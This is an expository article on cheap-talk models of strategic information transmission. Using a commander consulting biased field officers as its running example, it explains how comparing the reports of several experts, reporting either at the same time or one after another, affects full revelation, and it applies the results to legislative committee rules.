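# Extracting information by checking experts against each other, and where this fails in large groups

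## Why does a single biased expert not tell everything?

A commander must decide how many reinforcements to send to one part of a front. The right number depends on the enemy's strength there, which she cannot see from headquarters, so she asks a field officer who can. Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008) open *Aggregation of Expert Opinions* with a similar example and point out that such officers may exaggerate the enemy's strength to get more resources or to avoid fighting altogether.

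If the commander asks only one officer, she has nothing to compare his answer with. If she asks several who have looked at the same enemy, she can compare their reports, and an officer who exaggerates risks standing out. How much she can learn this way is a question in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It depends on what the officers know in common, how many of them there are, and what the commander can promise or pay. We start with a single officer because any scheme that uses more people has to do better than he does.

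The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision but that the decision maker cannot observe, here the enemy's strength. An *expert* is anyone who has information about the state and cares about the decision, such as the field officer, a juror or a poll respondent. His *bias* is the distance between the action he wants and the action the decision maker would want if she knew the state. An officer who always wants 50 more soldiers than the commander would want if she knew the enemy's strength has a bias of 50. His report is *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be proved, as when he gives only his word rather than a photograph of the enemy's camp. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) uses the term in this sense.

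Theorists predict what people will say and do in such a situation by looking for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs under which everyone acts optimally at every point, including after an unexpected message. The decision maker knows the expert's strategy and uses it to interpret his message, following the rules of probability wherever they apply. An equilibrium has *full revelation* if she acts as if she knew everything the experts know. *Commitment* is her ability to fix in advance how reports will determine the action, and to keep to it. Without commitment, a commander hears the report and then does whatever looks best to her, and the officer chooses his words knowing this.

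### The uniform-quadratic model

The standard account of one expert and one decision maker comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), which makes fairly general assumptions about preferences. Much of the later literature uses a special case, the uniform-quadratic model, which *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) describes as notable for its tractability.

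The state is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert observes θ exactly and sends a message. The decision maker reads the message and chooses an action y, which is also a number. Her loss is

(y − θ)²

and the expert's loss is

(y − θ − b)²,

where b > 0 is his bias. She wants the action to equal the state, and he wants it higher than the state by b. Each person's payoff is the loss with a minus sign in front, so zero is the best possible result. Both of them know b. If the decision maker learned nothing at all she would choose y = 1/2, and her expected payoff would be −1/12, or about −0.0833.

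The conflict in this model is only partial. The officer wants too many reinforcements, but he still wants fewer against a weak enemy than against a strong one. This shared interest makes communication possible. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk describes a contrasting case, in which the sender always wants the same one of two actions, whatever the state. His messages carry no information in any equilibrium, because he would send whichever message was most likely to get him that action.

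Partial agreement is not enough for full honesty. Suppose the officer reports the truth in every state and the commander, believing him, sets y equal to the number he reports. If b is 1/40 and the true state is 0.5, the officer wants an action of 0.525, and he can get it by reporting 0.525. If the commander corrected for this by subtracting 1/40 from every report, he would report 0.55 instead. A cleverer code does not help either. Full revelation requires that the commander can work out each state from the message it leads to, but in state 0.5 the officer can always send the message that belongs to state 0.525. The argument requires only that b is not zero, so even a tiny bias rules out full revelation.

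### Reports in intervals

Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the expert divides the range of possible states into intervals and in effect tells the decision maker only which interval the state lies in. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counterexample to these and a correct proof of the theorem.) The wording of the messages is arbitrary. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, notes that swapping the meanings of the messages gives another equilibrium, so "weak" and "0.2" work equally well as names for the same interval.

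One condition fixes where the intervals break. When the decision maker learns that θ lies in a certain interval, her best action is its midpoint, because every state in the interval is equally likely. Now consider the officer when the state lies exactly on the break between two intervals. He must be indifferent between the two messages. If he strictly preferred the higher one, he would also prefer it in states just below the break, and he would not stick to the lower message there. Call the break a₁, and let the lower interval begin at a₀ and the upper one end at a₂. His favourite action is a₁ + b, and with squared losses he is indifferent when the two midpoints lie equally far from it:

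(a₁ + b) − (a₀ + a₁)/2 = (a₁ + a₂)/2 − (a₁ + b).

Rearranging gives

a₂ − a₁ = (a₁ − a₀) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The intervals lengthen upward because the officer would like to push the action up a little. He doesn't, because the next message up is so vague that sending it would push the action up too far.

If b = 1/40, each interval is 4b = 0.1 longer than the one before it. Four intervals have lengths x, x + 0.1, x + 0.2 and x + 0.3, which must add up to 1, so x = 0.1. The breaks fall at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the four messages lead to the actions 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. At the break of 0.3, for example, the officer would like 0.325, and the actions 0.20 and 0.45 are both 0.125 away from it. A fifth interval does not fit because the extra lengths would add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1, leaving nothing for the first interval.

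The interval lengths determine the decision maker's expected payoff. If an interval has length w, the state falls in it with probability w and the average squared error within it is w²/12, so it contributes w³/12 to her expected loss. For b = 1/40, the total loss is (0.001 + 0.008 + 0.027 + 0.064)/12, so her expected payoff is −0.0083. Without advice, her expected loss would be ten times as large. Nearly two thirds of the loss with advice comes from the top interval, where the officer reports only that the state is above 0.6.

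If the bias b is 1/9, then 4b = 4/9 and there is room for only two intervals, which meet at 5/18, or about 0.28. The officer can say only "low" or "high", and "high" covers almost three quarters of all states. The expected payoff falls to −0.0332, a loss about four times as large as the earlier one.

In general, N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. If the bias b is 1/4 or more, not even two intervals fit, and the officer cannot credibly convey any information. The number of intervals grows slowly as the bias shrinks, and a bias of one thousandth still permits only 22.

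The finest division is never the only equilibrium when more than one interval fits. With b = 1/40 there are also equilibria with three intervals, two, or one, in which the decision maker's payoffs are −0.0109, −0.0215 and −0.0833. In the one-interval equilibrium, called babbling, she ignores whatever the officer says, so he has no reason to make it informative. A babbling equilibrium exists however small the bias is. Sobel and Crawford showed, under some further assumptions, that before the expert learns the state both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and payoff comparisons usually use that one. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two views that economists have sometimes held, that communication generally leads to efficient results and that nobody should ever believe it, and the case of b = 1/40 supports their position.

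The expert does not benefit from this vagueness. In the uniform-quadratic model, his expected loss in any equilibrium equals the decision maker's plus b². If he could commit to complete honesty before learning the state, he would lose only b², so he would choose to do so. But once he knows the state, he wants to distort his report, and she knows this, so both end up worse off.

### Talk, commitment and money

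*Cheap Talk*, an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, lists longer conversation, additional experts, and contracts as ways for the decision maker to learn more. Longer conversation can help even with a single expert. Valsecchi describes a scheme in which the expert and the decision maker first exchange messages whose outcome is partly random, and the expert then decides whether to say more. This improves on the interval equilibria if the conflict is not too extreme, because the expert can no longer be sure which action a message will produce.

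Contracts involve two powers, commitment and money, and a decision maker may have only one of them. The simplest use of commitment is to let the expert decide. He then chooses θ + b in every state, and the decision maker's payoff is −b². She has to commit to this because, when the officer orders 0.525, she can infer that the state is 0.5 and would like to overrule him. If he expects her to do so, they are back to cheap talk.

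The decision maker cannot pay the officer for being right, since nobody can verify the state, but she can base his pay on what he reports. Krishna and Morgan show that if she can pay him but cannot fine him, the cheapest payment that makes him tell the whole truth is 2b(1 − θ) for a report of θ. The pay falls as the report rises, reaching zero at the highest possible report. Near the truth, the officer's gain from pushing the action slightly upward equals the pay he would lose. The decision maker does not have to commit in advance to how she will act, because once she knows the state she takes the action she prefers. On average she pays b.

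That is a bad bargain, as the decision maker's expected payoffs in the two worked cases show.

| Arrangement | b = 1/40 | b = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | −0.0833 | −0.0833 |
| Talk alone, most intervals | −0.0083 | −0.0332 |
| The expert decides | −0.0006 | −0.0123 |
| Payment for the whole truth | −0.0250 | −0.1111 |

If the expert's bias is 1/9, paying for full honesty leaves the decision maker worse off than deciding with no information. Krishna and Morgan find that in this model, paying for full honesty is always worse for her than offering no contract. It is expensive because whatever she pays for honesty in high states, she must also add to the payment in every lower state, or the expert would report a high state instead. If she can commit to payments but not to actions, she does best to pay for exact reports in at most the lowest quarter of states and rely on talk for the rest.

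Even if the decision maker can commit to both payments and actions, she does not pay for full information. With b = 1/40, she pays only in states below 1/40, lets the expert have his favourite action in the middle range, and never takes an action above 39/40, whatever he reports. For small biases, commitment to actions matters more than payments. Letting the expert decide beats the best contract without commitment to actions unless b exceeds 0.244, which is close to the point where talk alone conveys no information.

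### How much the experts' knowledge overlaps

None of these arrangements tests the officer's report against anything, but adding a second officer makes a test possible. *Cross-verification* means judging one expert's report by whether it agrees with another's. Its power depends on *overlap*, the degree to which one expert's information predicts another's. Valsecchi remarks that results about several experts need strict assumptions about how their observations are jointly distributed.

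At one extreme, the experts hold unrelated pieces of information. One officer has counted the enemy's guns and another has measured the depth of a river the troops must cross. The commander needs both facts, but neither helps her guess the other, so she cannot catch a lie about the river by asking about the guns. Gerardi and colleagues cite as an example a 2002 model by Wolinsky, which has no common state and in which each expert's information is independent of the others'.

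More often, several people observe the same state with some error. Suppose two officers look at one enemy through fog, and each judges correctly whether it is strong or weak 80 percent of the time. Their observations are *conditionally independent signals* if a mistake by one officer does not change the chance that the other is mistaken. Two such officers will contradict each other 32 percent of the time even if both are honest, so disagreement gives the commander reason for suspicion but hardly proof of lying. If each is right 99 percent of the time, honest disagreement drops to about 2 percent, and conflicting reports are much stronger evidence that someone is lying. According to Gerardi and colleagues, Austen-Smith was the first to focus on experts with imperfect information, in 1993.

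At the other extreme, the officers have identical knowledge because both know θ exactly. If their reports differ, at least one of them has lied, though the difference doesn't show which one. Talk alone can bring out the whole truth in some settings but not others. Valsecchi writes that Krishna and Morgan showed in 2001 that full revelation is impossible when two such experts speak one after the other, and that Battaglini showed in 2002 that it is possible when the state consists of several numbers instead of one.

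## How can two experts who know the same facts be led to tell the truth?

Suppose the commander sends two officers to look at the same stretch of front. Both see the enemy's strength θ exactly, and both report at the same moment, so neither can fit his words to the other's. (If one of them speaks second, the results change.)

Honest reports match, so the commander can easily detect a lie, but it is harder to decide how to respond without knowing who lied. If the officers report 0.6 and 0.5, the first may have exaggerated a state of 0.5, or the second may have played down a state of 0.6. She therefore needs a *punishing action*, which is an action she takes after conflicting reports that leaves the liar no better off than telling the truth, whichever officer lied.

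Call the two reports r₁ and r₂ and the officers' biases b₁ and b₂. If officer 1 is the liar, the true state is r₂. Honesty would have given him the action r₂, which is |b₁| away from his favourite, r₂ + b₁. An action y therefore deters him if

|y − (r₂ + b₁)| ≥ |b₁|.

If officer 2 is the liar, the true state is r₁, and y deters him if

|y − (r₁ + b₂)| ≥ |b₂|.

The commander can ignore the possibility that both lied, because an equilibrium only has to withstand one person changing his behaviour at a time. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) extend a result by Battaglini to show that full revelation is possible exactly when, for every pair of conflicting reports, some available action satisfies both of these conditions. The probability of each state makes no difference.

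How the commander can respond to conflicting reports depends on whether she can commit to a response in advance. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, observes that commitment would make a decision maker's task much easier, since she could threaten to answer any disagreement with a policy that is bad for everyone. Our commander cannot commit to sending a ruinous number of soldiers, so her response to a mismatch must be the best action given some belief she could hold about the enemy. With squared losses, that action is the state's expected value under her beliefs, which always lies between 0 and 1. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium lets her believe almost anything after a pair of reports that should never occur, so she can choose any action in that range.

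### Officers who both want more

If both officers want more reinforcements than the commander would send, she can act on the lower report. For example, if they report 0.6 and 0.5, she chooses 0.5.

Suppose officer 2 is honest and the state is 0.5. If officer 1 reports more than 0.5, the lower report is still 0.5, so the commander's action doesn't change. If he reports less, her action falls, although he wants it to be higher. He cannot gain by lying, and neither can officer 2 if officer 1 is honest. Acting on the lower report is also the commander's best choice if she believes the higher one is false, which is a natural suspicion when both officers want more soldiers than she does. If both wanted fewer, she would act on the higher report instead.

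The rule works however large the biases are. A single officer with a bias of 1/4 can convey nothing credible, but two such officers can credibly tell the commander everything they know. This raises her expected payoff from −0.0833 to zero without payments or commitment.

The check guards against only one officer lying at a time. Suppose the officers' biases are 1/40 and 1/9, the state is 0.5, and both report 0.525. The reports match, so the commander believes them and sets the action at 0.525. This is officer 1's favourite action. Officer 2 would like 0.611, but he also prefers 0.525 to 0.5, so both officers gain from the lie.

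The officers do not need a binding agreement to inflate their reports. Once both report 0.525, officer 1 has the action he wants, and officer 2 cannot push it higher because the commander acts on the lower report. Neither officer needs to be sure that the other will inflate, because an inflated report has no effect if the other is honest and helps if he inflates too. As long as the commander keeps to the rule, an officer who reports his own favourite action never does worse than an honest one and sometimes does better. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but neither officer gains by sticking to it.

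The commander's loss from this depends on the smaller of the two biases, because the less biased officer doesn't want to inflate any further. If the smaller bias is 1/40, her payoff is about −0.0006, the same as if she had let the less biased officer decide, and still far better than the −0.0083 she can get by talking to him alone. If both officers have a bias of 1/2, however, a commander who trusted matching reports would do worse than one who ignored them. If she subtracted the expected exaggeration from the lower report, both officers would gain by exaggerating more.

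### Officers who want opposite things

Now suppose officer 2 commands the neighbouring sector and would rather keep the reserves near him. He wants fewer soldiers sent than the commander does, so b₂ is negative, while b₁ is still positive. Acting on the lower report no longer works, because officer 2 could understate the enemy's strength to reduce the number sent. Acting on the higher report would also fail, because officer 1 could overstate the enemy's strength to increase it.

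No joint lie helps both officers. Any action above the true state is worse for officer 2 than one that matches it, and any action below the true state is worse for officer 1. The commander therefore need not worry about collusion unless one officer can compensate the other.

She still has to deter each officer from lying alone. Let b₁ be 0.1 and b₂ be −0.15, and suppose officer 1 reports 0.6 and officer 2 reports 0.5.

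If the state is really 0.5, officer 1 has exaggerated. His favourite action is 0.6, and he prefers anything between 0.5 and 0.7 to the 0.5 he would have got by being honest. If the state is really 0.6, officer 2 has understated it. His favourite action is 0.45, and he prefers anything between 0.3 and 0.6 to the 0.6 he would have got by being honest. Choosing the midpoint, 0.55, would reward whichever officer had lied, because it falls in both ranges. To avoid both ranges, the commander must choose an action of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.

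An action of 0.3 is just harsh enough that neither officer gains by lying. If officer 1 lied, he ends up 0.3 away from his favourite action instead of 0.1. If officer 2 lied, he ends up 0.15 away, the same distance as if he had told the truth.

The size of the officers' biases determines whether there is always an action that deters both from lying. The case is easy when officer 1, who wants more, gives the lower report. Any action between the two reports then deters both, because whoever lied has moved the action in the direction he dislikes.

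In the other case, r₁ is greater than r₂. The commander has to stay out of two ranges:

- from r₂ to r₂ + 2b₁, where officer 1 would profit from having exaggerated;
- from r₁ − 2|b₂| to r₁, where officer 2 would profit from having understated.

The ends of the ranges are safe, because there the liar gains nothing by lying. The commander can try the two extreme actions. Sending the minimum, y = 0, deters both officers if r₁ is at least 2|b₂|. Sending the maximum, y = 1, deters both if r₂ is at most 1 − 2b₁. If neither works, r₁ is below 2|b₂| and r₂ is above 1 − 2b₁. The range that tempts officer 1 then runs from r₂ past the top of the scale, and the range that tempts officer 2 runs from r₁ down past the bottom. Since r₂ is below r₁, the ranges overlap and together cover every action from 0 to 1, so no action deters both officers.

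Two reports can cause this trouble only if there is room for both between 1 − 2b₁ and 2|b₂|. There is room exactly when 1 − 2b₁ is less than 2|b₂|, or in other words when b₁ + |b₂| is greater than 1/2. A punishing action therefore exists for every pair of conflicting reports exactly when

|b₁| + |b₂| ≤ 1/2.

Biases of 0.3 and −0.3 break this condition. If officer 1 reports 0.55 and officer 2 reports 0.45, no action deters both from lying. Any action above 0.45 rewards officer 1 for exaggerating when the state is 0.45, and any action below 0.55 rewards officer 2 for understating when the state is 0.55. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when full revelation is impossible, every equilibrium has a range of states in which the action differs from the true state by more than some fixed amount.

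The limit of 1/2 is half the width of the range of possible states. The width matters because the commander cannot credibly act as if the enemy were stronger than the strongest enemy possible, so a narrow range leaves her only mild punishments. If the state could be any number, she could always find a harsh enough punishment, and two opposed officers could reveal everything whatever their biases.

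### What the commander has to believe

In the worked example, the commander chooses 0.3 only if that is her average estimate of the state, yet one officer reported 0.6 and the other 0.5. If just one of them lied, the state is either 0.6 or 0.5. To justify 0.3, she has to believe that both probably lied and that the enemy is much weaker than either said. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits this odd belief, but Battaglini objects that such beliefs are ad hoc.

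The punishment also stays large when the disagreement is small. Suppose the same officers report 0.501 and 0.499. The forbidden ranges then cover 0.201 to 0.699, so the commander must move the action by at least about 0.2 in response to a discrepancy of 0.002. Ambrus and Takahashi examine a stricter standard, *diagonal continuity*, under which nearly identical reports must lead to nearly the same action as identical ones. The lower-report rule meets this standard, since reports of 0.501 and 0.499 lead to an action of 0.499. With opposed officers and a single number to report, no fully revealing equilibrium can meet the standard, because the jump is always at least twice the smaller bias. They find that when the state consists of two numbers and the set of possible states has a smooth boundary, the standard rules out full revelation for any two biases that point in different directions, however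 small they are.

Battaglini also tests equilibria by adding a tiny chance that an officer has unknowingly seen a wrong number. Honest officers will then occasionally contradict each other, and the commander has to interpret the contradiction using probability rather than choose a convenient belief. If the officers are equally likely to be wrong, her best estimate is about halfway between their reports. But then officer 1 can raise the action by exaggerating, even when his colleague is honest. The lower-report rule and the harsher punishments therefore both fail, and Battaglini concludes that no fully revealing equilibrium about a single number survives this test.

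Doubt about the officers' motives does less harm. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) shows that wherever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one that is robust to the decision maker's uncertainty about the experts' biases. Under the lower-report rule, for example, the commander has to know that both officers want more soldiers than she does, but she doesn't need to know how many more.

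### Adding a third officer

With three officers who all know the state, the commander can act on any number that at least two of them report. If two are honest, the third is never *pivotal*, meaning that his report cannot change her action. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium for biases of any size and in any direction. The belief behind the rule is also easy to accept, because when two officers agree and one does not, the commander only has to suppose that the odd one out has lied. She no longer needs to find an action that deters two suspects at once.

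This makes the problem trivial as long as the officers do not collude. But if two of them want more soldiers, they can agree to report 0.525 when the state is 0.5, and the commander will believe them over the honest third. Among any three biased officers, at least two must be biased in the same direction, because each wants either more soldiers or fewer. A commander who fears collusion may therefore be safer with two officers who have opposite biases than with three, provided the two biases are small enough for her to punish contradictory reports.

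The incentive to be honest is also weak, because an officer who cannot change the decision has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

### Questions with more than one dimension

So far the commander has punished contradictions. When a decision involves several numbers, she can sometimes arrange the questions so that the experts can't contradict each other. Battaglini's main result uses this idea by having each expert supply only the part of the answer on which he and the decision maker want the same thing.

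Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who must divide a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. She consults a left-wing analyst, who wants more spent on education than she would, and a right-wing analyst, who wants more spent on the military. Neither is biased about healthcare, and both know the best division. She sets the education budget from the right-wing analyst's report and the military budget from the left-wing analyst's report, and gives the rest to healthcare.

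The right-wing analyst's report fixes the amount for education, so the left-wing analyst can only move money between the military and healthcare. On that question he wants what the policymaker wants, so he does best by telling the truth. The same is true of the right-wing analyst, who can only move money between education and healthcare. Because the analysts answer different questions, the policymaker never has to adopt a strange belief to explain a pair of reports.

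Battaglini shows that with squared losses and two dimensions, the two experts can be led to tell the truth whenever their biases do not lie along the same line, however large those biases are. The truthful equilibrium still holds if the experts make small mistakes, and neither expert needs to know what the other wants.

He introduces the idea with the 1977 debate in the US House of Representatives over the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and the environment, while their opponents argued almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. The debate is evidence that lobbies specialise, but it is weaker evidence that they specialise in the way the theory requires, because each side spoke about the issue it cared about most. In the budget example, each analyst speaks instead about the trade-off on which he agrees with the policymaker.

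The construction also assumes that every combination of reports describes a possible state, which is not true of a real budget. Suppose the right division is 50 percent for education, 40 percent for the military and 10 percent for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst reports that education needs 70 percent, the two reports add up to 110 percent. The policymaker then knows that someone has lied, and she must again look for a punishing action.

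In this case she can spend everything on healthcare, which gives each analyst as little as possible of what he wants more of. That would be the right policy in some possible state, so she can justify it by believing she is in that state. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when biases are very large, full revelation requires a single possible state whose right policy is as bad as possible for both experts in this sense. Two officers who both want more soldiers meet this requirement, because sending the minimum displeases both, but two officers who want opposite things do not. If the set of possible states has a smooth boundary, like a disc, only experts whose biases point in exactly the same direction meet it.

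### Committees in a legislature

Political scientists have used these models to study why legislatures give power to committees. A legislature often does not know what a policy will do, while a specialised committee's members know more but want something different. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel based their informational theory of committees on this problem in articles published in 1987 and 1989.

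The 1989 model has two informed committee members with equal and opposite biases. One wants a higher policy than the legislature's median voter, and the other wants a lower one. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, put the model into uniform-quadratic form and compare two procedures. Under the *open rule*, both members make recommendations and the legislature may adopt any policy, which puts it in the same position as the commander with two opposed officers. Under the *closed rule*, one member proposes a bill, the other can only make a speech, and the legislature must choose between the bill and the status quo.

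In the equilibria that Gilligan and Krehbiel found, committee members convey less information under both rules when they are more extreme. Krehbiel later named this the outlier principle. The closed rule also brings out more information than the open rule, but the resulting policy is, on average, further from what the legislature wants.

The results for the open rule depend on how the legislature responds to conflicting recommendations. As Battaglini and colleagues point out, the legislature in Gilligan and Krehbiel's construction ignores them. If it acts as if it had heard nothing, it chooses 1/2, which is often too mild to deter a lie. Suppose each member's bias has size b = 0.1 and the state is 0.45. The member who wants a higher policy would like 0.55. Honesty gives him 0.45, but he can get 0.5 by contradicting his colleague. In states just above 1/2, the other member has the same incentive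 to lie. One of them gains by lying whenever the state is within 2b of the middle, so the legislature learns only that the state is in that interval. The interval has length 4b, so the expected loss is (4b)³/12, which grows with the cube of the bias.

A harsher response removes the problem. Krishna and Morgan found in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (*American Political Science Review*, 2001) that the open rule can achieve full efficiency when the committee members have opposed biases. If both biases have size b, a punishing action exists as long as b ≤ 1/4, and up to that point the legislature can learn everything. Battaglini notes that Gilligan and Krehbiel had never proved full revelation impossible when both members report at once.

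The legislature's expected payoffs under the open rule show how much depends on its response to a contradiction.

| Source of advice | b = 1/40 | b = 1/9 | b = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, most intervals | −0.0083 | −0.0332 | −0.0833 |
| Two opposed members, contradictions ignored | −0.0001 | −0.0073 | −0.0833 |
| Two opposed members, contradictions punished | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At b = 1/4, a legislature learns the exact state if it punishes contradictions, but gains nothing from its committee if it ignores them. The players, their knowledge and their biases are the same in both rows.

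Krishna and Morgan found that some inefficiency always remains under the closed rule. When the two members contradict each other, the legislature can only pass the bill or keep the status quo, and sometimes neither is a punishment. Suppose the status quo is 0.4 and each member's bias has size 0.1. The member who wants a higher policy proposes 0.5, and his colleague says in a speech that the state is 0.45. If the speech is true, passing the bill rewards the proposer for exaggerating. If the bill is honest, rejecting it gives the speaker 0.4, which is the policy he wants. Under the open rule, the legislature could have avoided this problem by choosing a more extreme policy. Krishna and Morgan also found that full efficiency is possible under the *modified rule*, which lets both members propose bills and the legislature choose between those and the status quo.

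They also report that every equilibrium with a "homogeneous" committee is inefficient, whatever the rule. As Battaglini and colleagues explain, the models represent such a committee by a single informed member, so the finding extends the familiar result that one biased expert does not tell everything. It does not contradict the lower-report rule, under which two experts with similar biases, reporting separately, can reveal everything. For a homogeneous committee, Krishna and Morgan agree with the earlier work that the closed rule brings out more information than the open rule, and they find that this gain always outweighs the legislature's loss from a policy tilted towards the committee.

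Krehbiel accepted that the new results for homogeneous committees changed little, but he objected to those for committees with opposed members, partly because he found the signalling implausible. He conceded that the idea of a signal is somewhat hazy in all such models, but thought it distinctly less believable in Krishna and Morgan's main result than in the earlier ones. The jumps calculated above give his objection some support. To sustain full honesty, a legislature that hears two almost identical recommendations must adopt a policy well away from both, and both members must expect it to do so.

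His other objection was empirical. If opposed committee members reveal everything under the open rule, a legislature has no informational reason to restrict its own choices when a committee is divided. Yet studies had found that legislatures tended to use more restrictive rules with more divided committees. Krishna and Morgan's equilibria don't fit that pattern, but Gilligan and Krehbiel's less efficient ones do.

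This evidence counts against the claim that legislatures play the efficient equilibrium, but not against the proof that the equilibrium exists. It is also indirect, because legislatures may restrict amendments for other reasons, such as enforcing bargains over spending. Evidence about who sits on committees is a problem for Krehbiel's side too. The outlier principle implies that a legislature seeking information should avoid extreme committees, but Battaglini reports that Krehbiel's own 1991 study found a statistically significant ideological bias in about a third of congressional committees, including Foreign Affairs and Armed Services. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, moderately extreme members cost the legislature no information, so their presence is less puzzling.

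Records of votes and rules cannot easily settle the dispute because they do not show what committee members privately knew when they gave their advice. Battaglini and colleagues saw this problem in the field studies in general, so they tested the two sets of equilibria in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the state.

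## What changes when the second expert hears the first?

Suppose the commander calls both officers into her tent. Officer 1, which from here on means whoever speaks first, states the enemy's strength aloud. Officer 2 hears him and then speaks, and the commander decides. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan 1999; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2001) studies this kind of advice. Both officers still know θ exactly, everyone knows the biases, and the commander still cannot commit to a response.

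Full revelation is no longer possible once officer 2 can hear officer 1. Krishna and Morgan prove that no perfect Bayesian equilibrium achieves it, whichever way the two officers are biased.

### Why the lower-report rule unravels

Two officers both want more soldiers, with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, and their commander acts on the lower report. The state is 0.5, and officer 1 says 0.525. If the officers reported at the same time, an honest report of 0.5 from officer 2 would keep the action at 0.5. But officer 2 hears officer 1 first, and repeating 0.525 gets him closer to the 0.611 he wants than an honest report would. So he repeats it, and officer 1 exaggerates because he expects this.

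Officer 2 could solve the problem by promising to tell the truth whatever he hears, if officer 1 believed him. Officer 1 would then be honest, and officer 2 would never have to keep the promise. Krishna and Morgan note that these strategies form an equilibrium in a weaker sense, which ignores how people behave after events that should not happen. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes them because officer 2 would break his promise if he heard a slight exaggeration.

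A cleverer rule would not let the commander learn every state. Suppose it did, and that officer 1 is tempted in state 0.5 to send the message for state 0.51. Only officer 2's answer could deter him. Officer 2 wants 0.611, so he will not pull the action below 0.51. He might push it so high that even officer 1 regrets the lie. But if officer 2 wants to raise the action that much in state 0.5, he wants to even more in state 0.51. He would then raise it just as much after an honest message, and the commander would not learn that the state was 0.51.

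When the officers have opposed biases, the problem arises near the edge of the range. Suppose officer 1 has a bias of −1/12, so he wants fewer soldiers, and officer 2 has a bias of 1/12. In state 0.96, officer 1 would like to send the message that belongs to state 0.95. To deter him, officer 2 must be able to answer that message by raising the action to between 0.96 and 1, the highest the commander will go. But in state 0.95, officer 2 wants 1.033 and prefers any action in that range to 0.95, so he would object to an honest report in the same way.

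### Two officers who both want more

Krishna and Morgan find that when two officers are biased in the same direction, consulting both does not help the commander learn more. Among *monotonic* equilibria, in which her action never falls as the state rises, the best for her is one in which she listens only to the less biased officer.

Suppose the officers' biases are 1/40 and 1/9. If the commander hears only the less biased officer, whose report has breaks at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, her payoff is −0.0083. If neither officer knew about the other, she could add the more biased officer's single break at 0.278, which would give her five intervals instead of four and raise her payoff to −0.0081.

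This small gain disappears once the officers know about each other. The extra break makes the next higher message less vague, and its vagueness had kept officer 1 from exaggerating. When the state is 0.1, officer 1 wants an action of 0.125. Before, he chose between actions of 0.05 and 0.20, which were equally far from 0.125. Now the higher action is 0.189, which is closer, so he prefers it.

The argument generalizes because, at any break, the less biased officer must like the lower action at least as much as the higher one. Otherwise both officers would prefer the higher action in states just below the break, so officer 1 would send the higher message and officer 2 would go along with it. In the uniform-quadratic model, this means each interval must be at least 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the smaller bias. When the less biased officer advises alone, each interval is exactly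 4b longer. Adding a second officer can only make the lengths more uneven, which leaves the commander worse off.

The best equilibrium in which both officers matter has breaks at 0.014, 0.128 and 0.342. Officer 1 is indifferent at the lower two breaks. Officer 2 is indifferent at the top one, so the length of the top interval must exceed that of the interval below it by 4/9, and the top interval covers almost two thirds of all states. The commander's payoff is −0.0247, a loss three times as large as with officer 1 alone.

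Krishna and Morgan describe another equilibrium, in which officer 2 disciplines officer 1 to some extent. Officer 1 would sometimes like to suggest the lowest action but doesn't, because officer 2 would object and drive the action far too high. This threat deters only understatement, but the commander's problem with these two officers is that they exaggerate. Her payoff in this equilibrium is −0.0250.

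Officer 2 does not benefit from being heard either. His expected loss, like a single expert's, rises and falls with the commander's. Before anyone learns the state, all three would therefore agree to leave the more biased officer out. Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good.

The restriction to monotonic equilibria matters because non-monotonic ones exist. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the officers' biases are about 0.069 and 0.15. The commander chooses 0.19 for states between 0.1 and 0.28, but only 0.1475 for states between 0.28 and 0.34. Everyone would prefer 0.19 in the second range too, but if officer 1 proposed it there, officer 2 would object and the commander would choose 0.67. The commander's payoff in this equilibrium is about −0.027, which is worse than the −0.022 she would get by consulting officer 1 alone.

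The conclusion also depends on the officers having no evidence to show. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) studies senders who may have evidence, such as a photograph of the enemy's camp, and can show or hide it. If hiding evidence is costly, a first sender who wants a higher action discloses more when a second sender who also wants a higher action will speak after him. The decision maker is then always better off than with the first sender alone.

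### Two officers who want opposite things

If the commander consults only one of the two officers, whose biases are −1/12 and 1/12, that officer can tell her only which of two intervals the state lies in, one twice as long as the other, and her payoff is −0.028.

A simple division of labour raises the commander's payoff to −0.016. Officer 1, who wants fewer soldiers, says whether the state is above 7/9. If he says no, officer 2 says whether it is above or below 2/9. The commander chooses 8/9, 1/2 or 1/9 accordingly. Each officer is credible because he reports the news he would rather not give. Officer 1 has little reason to falsely call the enemy strong, and officer 2 has little reason to falsely call it weak. Officer 1 is indifferent between 1/2 and 8/9 when the state is 7/9, and officer 2 is indifferent between 1/9 and 1/2 when it is 2/9.

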